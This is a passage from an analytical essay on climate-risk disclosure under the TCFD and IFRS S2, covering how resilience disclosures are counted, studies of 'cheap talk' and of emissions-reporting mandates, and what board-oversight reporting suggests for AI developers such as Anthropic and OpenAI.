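The TCFD stressed that its review did not assess the quality of disclosures. The review is also only a rough count of which companies disclosed something. The TCFD checked the model that flagged relevant passages against human labels and gave it an F1 score for each item, where 1 is perfect. This score combines *precision*, the share of flagged passages that match, with *recall*, the share of matching passages that the model flags. The model scored 0.90 on targets but only 0.69 on resilience.

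The TCFD tuned the model so that precision and recall were about equal. For resilience, roughly 31 of every 100 passages it flagged in the test were wrong, and it missed about as many that it should have flagged. These errors roughly cancel out in a count of passages, but they may not in a count of companies. A single false match counts a company that disclosed nothing as having disclosed, while a company with several good passages is still counted if the model misses one. The annotators did only slightly better than the model, scoring 0.74 against the judgement of subject experts, so part of the problem is that people disagree about what a resilience disclosure is.

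The results changed with the software, which shows how much they depend on that definition. According to the accounting firm Deloitte, the TCFD's 2022 report found that 16 percent of companies made the resilience disclosure for fiscal year 2021. Under the new model, the figure for the same year was 9 percent. Most of the difference must come from the software, because the second sample was the first sample of 1,434 companies with only 69 removed. The TCFD warned readers not to compare the two sets of results. The figure of 11 percent is best read as "a small minority". The disclosure's last-place ranking is more reliable, because it came last under both models.

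The review also left out companies that do not report in English, because the model could not process other languages. It did not account for materiality either, so it counted companies as non-disclosers even when they had good reason to think climate change would barely affect them.

### The 2024 follow-up

The IFRS Foundation's *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) applied the same model to 3,814 companies for fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 44 percent made at least five of the eleven disclosures, up from 38 percent the year before, and 2 to 3 percent made all eleven. The foundation's sample was broader than the TCFD's, with nearly half the companies from Asia and Oceania, so the 44 percent does not represent a fall from the TCFD's 58 percent.

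The share of companies making the resilience disclosure rose from 9 to 11 percent, and it was again the least common disclosure. Emissions reporting rose by ten percentage points in the same year, to 63 percent. At two points a year, it would take about two decades for half of these companies to make the resilience disclosure.

Energy companies disclosed resilience most often, at 18 percent, compared with 15 percent of insurers. Only 7 percent of banks did so, even though the NGFS publishes scenarios made for them. Evidently, companies do not always publish what they learn from scenarios, even when suitable ones are available.

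### Cheap talk

Neither review distinguishes a precise disclosure from an empty one. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke tried to measure this difference among companies that had declared support for the TCFD, using ClimateBERT, a language model adapted to text about climate change. They concluded that this support was mostly "cheap talk" and that the companies chose to report mainly climate information that was not material. The TCFD's format may partly explain the second finding, since the procedural items are the only ones it expects every company to report.

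The same researchers then did a larger study, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk* (2024). They analysed 14,584 annual reports published between 2010 and 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large firms in developed countries. They used software to identify climate commitments and classify each as specific or vague. "We are committed to a sustainable future for cement" would be vague, while "we will cut emissions per tonne by 25 percent by 2030, from a 2015 base" would be specific. Companies with a larger share of vague commitments scored higher for cheap talk.

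Voluntary disclosure was often associated with more cheap talk, according to a summary of the findings in *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which uses the same classifiers. Companies that investors had targeted for pressure on climate produced less of it. Cheap talk was also associated with faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. The link with emissions matters most because it suggests that vague wording is a warning sign.

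These are correlations, so they do not show that joining a voluntary scheme makes a company vaguer. A company with little to say may join because joining takes little effort. The study also covers only annual reports, and in those years companies put much of their climate information in separate sustainability reports. This matters particularly for the TCFD, because a company with a careful scenario analysis in a separate document could look evasive. Finally, the index measures how vague a company's commitments are, and a company can make a specific promise about emissions without ever examining how a high carbon price would affect its earnings.

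### Scoring reports with a chatbot

Ni, Bingler and colleagues (2023) tried to grade reports directly in *CHATREPORT*. Their system splits a sustainability report into short chunks, retrieves about 20 that seem relevant to a TCFD item, and gives them to ChatGPT with the TCFD's detailed guidance. ChatGPT then writes an assessment and assigns a score from 0 to 100. The researchers scored 1,015 reports, mostly by companies listed in New York. 227 of the reports were from 2016, before the TCFD published its recommendations, and 777 were from 2021 and 2022.

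Scores were higher in the later group, and the researchers attributed this to the TCFD. The comparison is too simple to support that, because it did not include companies that the recommendations did not reach. Climate reporting was growing for many reasons over those years, and reports were also getting longer, from an average of 59 pages in 2017 to 70 in 2021. How much of the rise the TCFD caused is therefore unknown.

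Annotators checked 110 of the system's answers about ten reports. The source text fully supported 84 percent of the answers from ChatGPT but 69 percent of those from GPT-4, because GPT-4 drew more conclusions of its own. In one case the system joined the end of one chunk of text to the beginning of another and wrongly reported that the insurer Assurant faced a risk of higher costs for "tracking climate hazards". These results are for models from mid-2023, and newer ones would probably do better.

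A more basic problem is that the annotators checked whether answers were faithful to the reports, which does not establish that a report scoring 70 is better than one scoring 50. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to be optimistic and not critical enough of possible greenwashing, so they added instructions to counter this. They also warned that a high score for following the TCFD does not mean a company is committed to its climate goals. ChatReport is useful for finding passages in long documents, but its scores are weak evidence of disclosure quality.

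### What companies write about resilience

Closer readings of scenario disclosures are rarer and cover fewer companies. In its status report, the TCFD (2022) traced the reports of 12 companies over five years. Their resilience disclosures gradually included more numbers, and by 2021 about half of the companies gave some quantitative information. That is an improvement, but "some" could mean very little, and 12 companies are too few to generalize from.

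Other companies run scenarios without explaining what the results mean for their business. The consultancy EY found that only 35 percent of the financial institutions it examined used their scenario analysis to assess the resilience of their strategy and business model. EY sells advice on climate reporting, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the distinction between describing scenarios and assessing resilience is important. A bank can describe three scenarios in detail, with charts of temperature and carbon prices, without saying how resilient its strategy would be under them, which is what the TCFD asked companies to disclose.

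Most companies do not disclose information on specific scenarios, according to a review of reporting across several regions quoted in FM magazine's *Engagement, consistency key to bridging climate reporting gaps*. Without the name of the scenario, an investor cannot look up the carbon price or energy demand behind a company's claim, or compare that claim with a competitor's.

### Why the resilience disclosure lags

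Companies say that scenario disclosures are hard to make. The TCFD surveyed 206 companies that were using its recommendations or planned to, and asked them to rate how hard each item was to disclose. It also asked 42 investors, lenders and insurers how useful they found the information for financial decisions. The table gives the answers for seven items, with emissions split into two rows as in the survey.

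| Item | Companies that found it very difficult | Investors, lenders and insurers that found it very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 2% | 55% |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | 7% | 64% |
| How the company identifies and assesses risks | 9% | 64% |
| Targets | 26% | 52% |
| Impact on business, strategy and financial planning | 32% | 50% |
| Scope 3 emissions | 43% | 38% |
| Resilience under different scenarios | 52% | 38% |

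The two items that companies found hardest were also the two that the fewest readers called very useful. Investors probably care about resilience but cannot do much with what companies publish. About 70 percent of the same 42 respondents said disclosures would be more useful if companies tested their resilience against a standard scenario. Alternatively, investors may not care much about resilience, in which case companies are right to spend their time elsewhere. With so few respondents, either interpretation is tentative.

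Unwillingness does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least among companies that already use the TCFD format. Only 3 percent of the early adopters in the survey, and 6 percent of the recent ones, had no plans to make the resilience disclosure or were undecided, and 53 percent said they had made it for fiscal year 2021. The TCFD found it in far fewer company reports for that year, 9 percent using one model and 16 percent using another. The survey attracted companies with a particular interest in the TCFD, so a higher figure is natural, but the size of the gap also suggests that many companies count statements as resilience disclosures that an outside reader would not.

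#### Cost

The cost of a scenario exercise probably matters most for smaller companies. The work takes staff several months, which large companies can afford more easily, and the figures by company size fit this explanation. But 84 percent of the companies worth more than $12.3 billion still did not make the disclosure, and a team of a few people is a trivial expense for them. European companies in the TCFD's main sample were also four times as likely to make it as North American ones, even though the sample consists mostly of large companies in both regions.

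#### Data and method

Of the companies that named a specific problem with the strategy pillar, 36 percent mentioned scenario analysis, including the choice of scenarios and inputs. Deloitte suggested that the unpredictability of future climate scenarios might also add to the difficulty.

Many companies can estimate the cost of at least some climate risks. The TCFD analysed the answers of about 5,000 companies to a 2022 questionnaire from CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies. Eighty percent had identified a substantive climate risk, and 55 percent (72 percent among utilities) had estimated what one might cost them. Some of these answers were private, so companies may hold numbers that they do not put in their reports. But the questionnaire does not prove that companies could make the resilience disclosure, because estimating the damage from a flood is much easier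 than working out how a whole strategy would perform in a different economy.

Financial firms also face the difficulty of depending on other companies' data. To know how its loans would fare under a high carbon price, a bank needs to know how each borrower would fare. In a TCFD survey, asset managers and asset owners named insufficient information from the companies they invest in as their greatest challenge in climate reporting. Banks may have done so poorly, despite having scenarios made for them, partly because they are waiting for disclosures that their borrowers find too difficult to make.

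#### Fear of lawsuits

A resilience disclosure is a statement about the future, and some companies worry that shareholders will sue if it turns out to be wrong. *Paradigm Shift in Sustainability Disclosure Analysis* (2023), an early paper on ChatReport, lists legal liability and the lighter checks on sustainability reports among the reasons why most companies had put TCFD information in those reports instead of annual reports. The IFRS Foundation found that companies were about twice as likely to make a TCFD disclosure in a climate or sustainability report as in a financial filing.

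The foundation found that resilience was the least common item in financial filings, annual reports and sustainability reports alike. If liability were the main reason for the lag, companies would probably leave resilience out of their financial filings but discuss it fairly often elsewhere. The finding suggests that moving the disclosure to a safer document would not solve the problem, but it does not rule out fear of lawsuits, because a company can also face legal action over a sustainability report.

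#### No common scenarios

Neither the TCFD's format nor IFRS S2 includes a standard scenario, so every company has to choose its own and defend the choice. A standard scenario would save companies that work and let investors compare them, which most investors in the small survey wanted. Companies would still have to work out how customers and competitors would respond, which is the hardest part, and they would be no more willing to reveal commercially sensitive assumptions.

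These explanations reinforce one another. A company that is unsure of its method has more reason to fear publishing the result, and one that sees few competitors publish has little reason to go first. Difficulty seems to be the best-supported explanation, because companies themselves cite it and it fits the pattern in every type of report. However, it is also the explanation that reflects best on them, and a survey cannot show whether a company is unable to calculate its losses or would prefer not to.

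### Whether time and mandates solve the problem

Defenders of the TCFD can reply that scenario analysis was new to most companies and that disclosures improve with practice, and there is some evidence for this. Disclosure of resilience nearly tripled between 2020 and 2022, and the 12 companies that the TCFD followed added numbers as they gained experience. Companies that began using the recommendations before 2021 made an average of five of the eleven disclosures in their first year, while those that began later made or planned an average of eight.

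But growth in scenario disclosure also slowed, from five percentage points between 2020 and 2021 to two the following year. In the IFRS Foundation's broader sample, the disclosure rate rose only two points between 2022 and 2023. Companies improved faster on other items over the same period, so experience alone does not seem to be closing the gap.

Legal requirements may better explain the differences between regions. Europe led on resilience disclosure in both reviews, and Britain already had listing rules based on the TCFD, while the United States had no federal rule. But European companies also faced strong pressure from investors, so the regional figures cannot separate the effect of law from that of investors. Even in Europe, 78 percent of companies in the IFRS Foundation's sample did not make the resilience disclosure for 2023.

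The FCA's compliance figure for large companies' 2025 reports looks much better, at 92 percent. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the figure covers later reports from a different group of companies. But it measures compliance with a comply-or-explain rule, which is a different test from the one Bloomberg's model applied, and a company can satisfy a disclosure rule with a paragraph that gives investors very little information.

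The cheap talk research is another reason for caution about voluntary disclosure formats. Disclosures were less vague where investors pressed particular companies, which suggests that someone has to read the disclosure and object to it. Under a mandate, the regulator does this only if it checks the section's content as well as confirming that the section exists.

IFRS S2 may make it harder to judge from simple counts whether disclosure has improved. Where governments enforce the standard, the share of companies with a resilience disclosure should rise steeply from 11 percent. But companies can withhold the results of their analysis, so a reviewer who credits a single matching passage might count little more than an assertion of resilience as a disclosure. To judge improvement, the reviewer would have to look for the company's projected earnings in each scenario, the carbon price behind them,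 and the conditions under which its strategy would fail.

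## Whether climate disclosure changes share prices or company conduct

Companies that have to publish their greenhouse gas emissions tend to cut them. Several studies found cuts of about 7 or 8 percent relative to other companies, although in one of the most careful studies, the gap closed after about two years. The evidence on the narrative parts of the TCFD format, including scenario analysis, is much weaker. Investors place a higher value on American companies that do scenario analysis, but nobody has shown that the analysis is the reason.

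Disclosure could change what a company does in several ways. Investors might sell shares in companies that look risky, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money. Managers might learn, for example, how to save fuel or that their competitors emit less. Customers, journalists, campaigners and regulators might use the information to pressure the company. In *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, Witney (2026) reviewed the British research and found all of these channels plausible but none proven.

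### What investors pay for

In *Are climate scenario analysis disclosures valued by investors?*, Ding, Jona and colleagues (2025) studied listed US companies that voluntarily answered CDP's questionnaire between 2018 and 2022. Companies that did scenario analysis had higher market valuations than those that did not. Brad Potter, a co-author, explains in *Beyond Disclosure* that the difference was larger when a company used the analysis to inform its strategy. Investors gave less credit to companies that treated the exercise as exploratory or a low priority. They also tended to favour quantitative methods, but only at companies with the skills to use them. Potter does not report the size of these effects.

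The main problem is self-selection. Every company in the sample chose to answer the questionnaire, and each chose whether to run scenarios. A well-managed company with staff to spare is more likely to do scenario analysis and is probably worth more anyway. These traits could also explain the extra value of companies that use the analysis in their strategy, particularly since the companies reported that use to CDP themselves. The study therefore gives some support to the investor channel, but it cannot show that adopting scenario analysis would raise a company's value.

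In *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Bjarne Brié, Elizabeth Demers, Jurian Hendrikse and Marcel Metzner report that the sums of money companies attach to climate risks and opportunities had, on average, no relationship with the companies' market value or bid-ask spread. The spread is the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share, and it usually narrows when they have better information. The sums were large, with the average company in the global sample of voluntary disclosers putting its climate risks at about 5 percent of its assets.

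The researchers judged 42 percent of the figures to be of low quality or badly explained. Some companies reported the same amount for several different risks or typed in a placeholder such as "1", but removing the worst figures did not change the result. Investors did mark down companies that reported imminent physical risks or likely transition risks, so they seem to read the figures but ignore anything distant or uncertain. That is discouraging for the resilience disclosure, which mostly concerns distant and uncertain events. Investors may also be wrong to ignore some of this information, because the figures for opportunities predicted companies' later green revenue.

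The two studies are compatible, because investors could treat scenario analysis as a sign of good management while disregarding the numbers it produces.

### Britain's 2013 emissions rule

In October 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies incorporated in the UK to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. Most other European companies had no such duty, so researchers could use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in emissions at companies covered by the rule with the change at companies not covered. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out.

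In *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger report that average emissions fell between 2009–2012 and 2013–2016 by about 14 percent at UK companies and 4 percent at other European companies, a difference of about 10 percentage points. After adjusting for industry, size and other characteristics, they estimate that mandatory disclosure reduced emissions by about 15 percent. The study's weakness is its data, which combine figures that companies voluntarily gave CDP with estimates by commercial providers.

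*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used better data. Large industrial sites in the European Union's carbon market must report their emissions every year, and outside verifiers checked the figures in the same way before and after the British disclosure rule. The researchers followed 729 sites belonging to 24 affected UK companies and about 100 listed companies elsewhere in Europe from 2009 to 2018. The UK companies cut their direct emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others. Their emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10 percent, so they were not simply producing less.

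The cut appeared to cost companies little, since gross margins did not change significantly. With only 24 affected companies, though, the study could have missed a real cost. It estimated that production costs rose by about 7 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The effect also faded, as UK companies' emissions dropped as soon as the rule applied and stayed lower for two years, after which the two groups converged. Witney describes the reductions across the British studies as persistent, which is hard to reconcile with this result. An EU directive made large companies publish more non-financial information from 2017, so the comparison group may have caught up rather than British companies returning to their earlier practices. Either way, the 8 percent is an average over several years, not a saving that grows each year.

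The main reason to doubt a causal effect is that something else may have affected British companies in 2013. The researchers left out the energy sector because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge on electricity producers that year, but they could not rule out every other event. The same law introduced other reporting duties, including some on the environment.

The public could already look up these emissions site by site, and more than two-thirds of the affected companies took part in CDP, so the rule mainly put a total in a prominent document. Managers already knew how much their own sites emitted. If publishing the total caused the cut, they were probably reacting to what other people could now see, or to easier comparison with competitors.

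Not all the British evidence is so favourable. Witney reports that Tang and Demeritt (2018) found that emissions rose or fell steadily at about three-quarters of 139 companies from 2012 to 2015, with few substantial cuts. Their interviews suggested that companies in energy-intensive industries reduced emissions largely because it saved money.

### American factories and power plants

Since 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected and published emissions reports from large industrial facilities. Tomar (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) found that facilities cut emissions by 7.9 percent after the data came out. The cuts seemed to come from benchmarking, in which managers compare their plant with its peers. Measuring emissions without publishing them did not seem to be enough, and concern about future legislation seemed to motivate the cuts. This is the best support for the learning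 channel, though it rests on estimates of what the facilities emitted before they had to report.

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants required to report under the same programme lowered their emission rates by 7 percent relative to plants that were not. The effect was stronger when the owner was a publicly traded company. But some owners shifted emissions to plants too small to report. Emissions at some of these exempt plants rose by at least 25 percent, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021).

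This is bad for the climate, and if the rule pushes up emissions in the comparison group, the difference between the groups also overstates the benefit. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied whole companies instead of plants and found that companies under the programme cut their emissions intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than unaffected companies did, but did not cut their total emissions by more.

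### Tests of the TCFD format

The British and American rules dealt with a measured quantity, while a TCFD mandate also covers governance, strategy and risk management. The most thorough test of such a mandate comes from New Zealand, where the rules initially applied to about 170 large organisations. In *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework*, Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues (2026) used language models to score more than 700 reports on 58 items and on how much detail they gave. They found no significant relationship between a company's score and its emissions intensity the following year.

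The test compares each company with itself over time, after removing changes common to all companies in a given year. It has no comparison group of unaffected companies, and its emissions data end only one year after the first mandatory reports. A cement maker that decided to replace a kiln because of its first report would not have finished the work by then. The null result is a reason to doubt that disclosure has quick effects, but it provides little evidence about whether it has slower ones.

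The same evaluation offers some evidence that managers learn from disclosure. In interviews, organisations said their boards paid more attention to climate risk and scenario work made them think harder about uncertainty, although many relied on consultants. In a 2025 survey, 44 respondents rated the effect on their internal decisions at 5.3 out of 10 on average. These findings are self-reported, and the body that wrote the standards paid for the research. Investors and lenders said the reports were more transparent and comparable, but it was not yet clear how this had affected their decisions.

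An earlier paper, *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025), found that fund managers covered by the mandate lowered the carbon intensity of their portfolios relative to other managers. The 2026 evaluation, which had fuller data on 673 funds, found improvement across the whole market and a stronger effect among covered funds on only some measures. A fund can also lower its carbon intensity by selling its shares in a cement maker to another investor, which does not itself reduce the cement maker's emissions.

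Fewer studies have examined Britain's mandatory TCFD reporting. Gupta (2025), in *Mandatory TCFD Disclosure and Corporate Financial Performance*, used difference-in-differences and found that the rules raised companies' profitability, measured by return on assets and return on equity, especially at larger companies. A new section in the annual report seems unlikely to raise profits so quickly. The rules also arrived during the recovery from the pandemic and shortly before energy prices surged in 2022, and both events affected some companies far more than others. The study did not measure emissions.

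The most favourable result comes from companies that adopted the four pillars voluntarily. CDP reorganised its questionnaire around the pillars in 2018. Jeong-Bon Kim, Yi-Chun Chen and Aaron Yoon followed more than 14,000 companies in 91 countries from 2015 to 2020 and compared those that adopted the new format with similar companies that did not. Yoon reports in ECGI's *The Real Effect of Harmonizing Climate Disclosures* that adopters' Scope 1 emissions were 5.9 percent lower in the first year and 7.7 percent lower by the third. The cuts were largest in competitive global industries, where companies can easily compare themselves with rivals, and in countries with active stock markets, which supports both benchmarking and investor pressure as explanations. But companies that already planned to cut emissions had more reason to adopt a format that would display the cuts, so adoption may not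 have caused the whole difference.

### Numbers, narratives and compulsion

*Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (Tan, Luo and Su, 2026) comes closest to comparing numbers with narratives directly. The study covers disclosure rules from 45 countries between 2000 and 2023 and uses differences in when countries introduced them to estimate their effect. Mandates reduced emissions intensity by 7.5 percent on average. Rules specific to greenhouse gases worked better than general environmental, social and governance (ESG) rules, and compulsory rules worked better than those that let companies comply or explain. But the effect also varied with carbon pricing, and a country that passes a strict reporting law may be getting stricter about emissions in other ways.

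Numbers might work better because they are harder to improve by rewording. A cement maker that reports emissions of 2 million tonnes has to emit less or sell a kiln to report a lower figure next year, but it can improve its account of its own resilience by rewriting it. None of these studies isolates the effect of a government requiring companies to publish a scenario analysis, so the emissions results are weak support for that part of the TCFD format.

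Making disclosure mandatory also seems to matter for investors. Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure around the World* that ESG mandates made shares more liquid, meaning easier to trade without moving the price. The effect was strongest when a government body imposed the mandate and companies could not explain why they hadn't complied instead of complying. Countries may introduce such rules alongside other market reforms, which makes it harder to tell what caused the change. Mandates also do not guarantee that companies will report. Bourveau, Garel and Romec (2024) found in *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* that only half of the companies covered by a French carbon reporting law filed any report between 2014 and 2021.

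### Which channels need a listed company

There is decent evidence that climate disclosure changes share prices, though this can happen only at companies whose shares are traded. Jouvenot and Krueger found that when UK companies first published their emissions under the 2013 rule, share prices did worse than expected at companies that emitted more than their industry peers and better than expected at those that emitted less. Florackis and colleagues (2025), in *Stock market reaction to mandatory carbon disclosure announcements*, found little effect on the British market overall, but prices fell at carbon-intensive companies with many institutional shareholders, such as pension funds.

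A change in share price may not change how a company behaves. Witney points to research suggesting that managers pay little attention to changes in the cost of raising money and tend not to react to small ones. Lenders and private investors in an unlisted company could respond to disclosure much as stock market investors do, but they can often demand information privately, so a public report adds less.

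Managers can learn from disclosure whether or not their company is listed, but to benchmark, they need competitors that publish comparable figures. After the British rule, emissions became more similar within industries, as Jouvenot and Krueger expected if managers were learning from their peers. Unlisted companies can also face outside pressure, but only if there is a public document and people care about its contents. Jouvenot and Krueger also found that media controversies about pollution and climate increased at high-emitting UK companies relative to low-emitting ones.

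The difference matters when applying these results to AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI risk disclosure, cites the 8 percent cut as evidence that companies changed their behaviour once reporting became mandatory, but does not mention that the effect faded. It also notes that several developers of the most capable AI systems are not publicly listed. For those developers, the case for disclosure has to rest mainly on benchmarking and outside pressure. The best evidence for both comes from rules on greenhouse gas emissions, which companies already knew how to measure.

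## Disclosing board oversight: climate reports and AI developers

Governance disclosures show outsiders who in a company is supposed to know about a risk and act on it. This matters most for AI developers without publicly traded shares, because their critics and customers need to know whom to press. Descriptions of board oversight spread quickly in climate reporting, partly because they are easy to write. Some AI developers already have formal oversight bodies. Anthropic has published detailed rules on what its board and an outside trust receive and approve, while a committee of OpenAI's board has the final say on releasing new models. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

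### What the two governance items ask

The TCFD asks companies to describe the board's oversight of climate issues and management's role in handling them. Under its guidance, a company should explain which board committee handles climate, how often directors hear about it, and whether they consider it when they approve budgets, large investments and acquisitions. The company should also name the management post or committee responsible and explain how it reports to the board.

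The TCFD's guidance covered pay under metrics and targets. IFRS S2 also covers it under governance, where a company must disclose whether and how climate performance affects executives' pay, and how the board makes sure it has the right skills.

A cement maker could answer most of these questions by writing that its audit committee discusses climate twice a year. Or it could write that the committee rejected a new kiln in March because the kiln would lose money at carbon prices above $100 a tonne, and that a fifth of the chief executive's bonus depends on emissions. Both answers satisfy the TCFD's request for a description, but only the second includes a decision and a pay incentive that readers can compare with what the company does next.

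### How board oversight spread through climate reports

The share of companies describing their board's oversight rose from 39 percent for 2020 to 64 percent for 2022, according to ESG Today's *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks*. This is an increase of about 340 companies in the TCFD's sample. Of the eleven items, only the description of climate risks and opportunities grew faster. Some of those boards had probably just begun to discuss climate change, while others had discussed it for years without disclosing it, and a count of passages doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

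The pattern across disclosures suggests that much of the growth was easy to achieve. The TCFD found that board oversight was the most common of the eleven disclosures in North America, at 65 percent, but only the fifth most common in Europe.

| Item, fiscal year 2022 | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Board's oversight | 71% | 65% |
| Management's role | 60% | 42% |
| How climate fits into overall risk management | 35% | 22% |
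| Resilience under different scenarios | 24% | 6% |

North American companies disclosed board oversight of climate risk nearly as often as European companies did, but they were further behind on the disclosures that show whether anyone below the board was doing the work. At least 23 percent of the North American companies described the board's role but not management's. A board needs someone to bring it information about climate risk, so these companies either left out an important part of their oversight arrangements or had little to describe. Very few companies in the TCFD's survey had found board oversight very difficult to disclose.

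Disclosure of board oversight also varied by company size and industry. Eighty percent of the largest companies described it, compared with 49 percent of the smallest. Energy companies had the highest rate, at 76 percent, and technology and media companies had the lowest, at 43 percent. The TCFD suggested that technology companies disclose less in general because climate change affects them less. That explanation is reasonable, but the lower rate also means that the industry that produces AI had less practice with this kind of reporting than most.

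It is harder to establish whether the disclosures reflect real oversight. Self-selection is again a problem when comparing emissions at companies with and without a climate committee, and here it could bias the results in either direction. A company that already plans to cut emissions may set up a committee to supervise the work, while a heavy emitter criticized by investors may set one up to placate them.

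Tying pay to emissions targets raises the same difficulty and adds another, because the board can choose a target the company was going to meet anyway. If new kilns already on order will cut emissions per tonne by 12 percent, a bonus for cutting them by 9 percent adds no incentive to cut further.

The New Zealand evaluation by Gehricke and colleagues found that organisations reported more attentive boards, but that fuller disclosure had no measurable link with emissions intensity a year later, so the effect of disclosure remains uncertain.

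### Anthropic's board and trust

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It gives oversight roles to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Most of these roles concern the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

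| Who | What they receive | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The draft risk report, with comments from staff and any from outsiders | Whether the assessment is adequate, and whether to go ahead with development or release |
| Board | The approved report, and quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the policy | Changes to the policy; approval of a risk report in one special case |
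| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The approved report, and regular briefings | Whether to call for an external review, and who may conduct one; approval of a risk report in the same special case |
| External reviewers | The report with almost nothing blacked out | What to publish about it, apart from confidential details |

This goes well beyond a typical climate disclosure. It names a responsible officer, lists that officer's duties and gives a timetable for some of the reporting. It also shows that two executives ordinarily make the decision, and that the board and the Trust learn of it afterwards.

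Anthropic's policy has a special case for what it calls *marginal risk*. Suppose the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but wants to go ahead partly because competitors' models would pose much the same danger anyway. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. A check makes sense here, since any company in a race can make that argument and executives under commercial pressure will find it attractive. But the policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret its terms, so one of the two executives whose decision would need approval may also decide whether the argument's role was "major" enough to require it.

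On 29 April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Before then, the Trust had no formal right under the policy to demand a second opinion. It can now get one from people with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it can reject a reviewer who seems too sympathetic to the company.

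These powers have limits. A review that the Trust requests may be private. Without such a request, Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that the public version omits such information, which makes it harder for management to avoid a review by playing down the redactions.

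The timing of external review is a bigger weakness. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days after that. By then the executives have normally made their decision. A critical review could still embarrass the company or influence the next decision, but it would come too late to change the one it concerned. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

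The policy also gives the board a source of information besides the executives' risk report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board hears about these reports every quarter, whether or not an investigation confirms them. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. The policy does not link executives' pay to safety, so on that question it offers less than IFRS S2 requires on climate.

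The company has admitted breaking its own rules before. In October 2024 it listed several shortfalls from the policy's first year, including a round of tests that it finished three days late and others that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none posed more than minimal risk. One of its remedies was to extend the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That may be right, but readers have only the company's word for it, and the change relaxed a rule the company had failed to follow.

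### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's main oversight body is its board's Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The Chinese news article *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the committee has the final say over new model releases, including Astra, which OpenAI deployed in early September. On paper, this is a stronger power than Anthropic's board ordinarily has, because the committee can stop a release without first showing that a special condition applies.

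The committee also gained expertise in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it and OpenAI's nonprofit board. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training language models on human feedback and later founded a research centre on AI alignment. His appointment is hard to dismiss as symbolic, because he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Rather than asking readers to trust the company because he had joined, he said the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

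Management's role is less clear from outside. In July 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. People can describe the same reorganisation as a closure or a reassignment. A good disclosure under the TCFD's second governance item would have narrowed the dispute by letting readers compare the team's leader, duties and reporting line with those of the year before.

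A committee also depends on staff willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. OpenAI defended the decision and alleged a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three researchers are parties to the dispute, so their account needs corroboration. But if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, the committee could keep its full powers over releases and still learn less about what is being released.

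### The White House Accord

Executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In the accord, the six companies made a common set of promises about oversight. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

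- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

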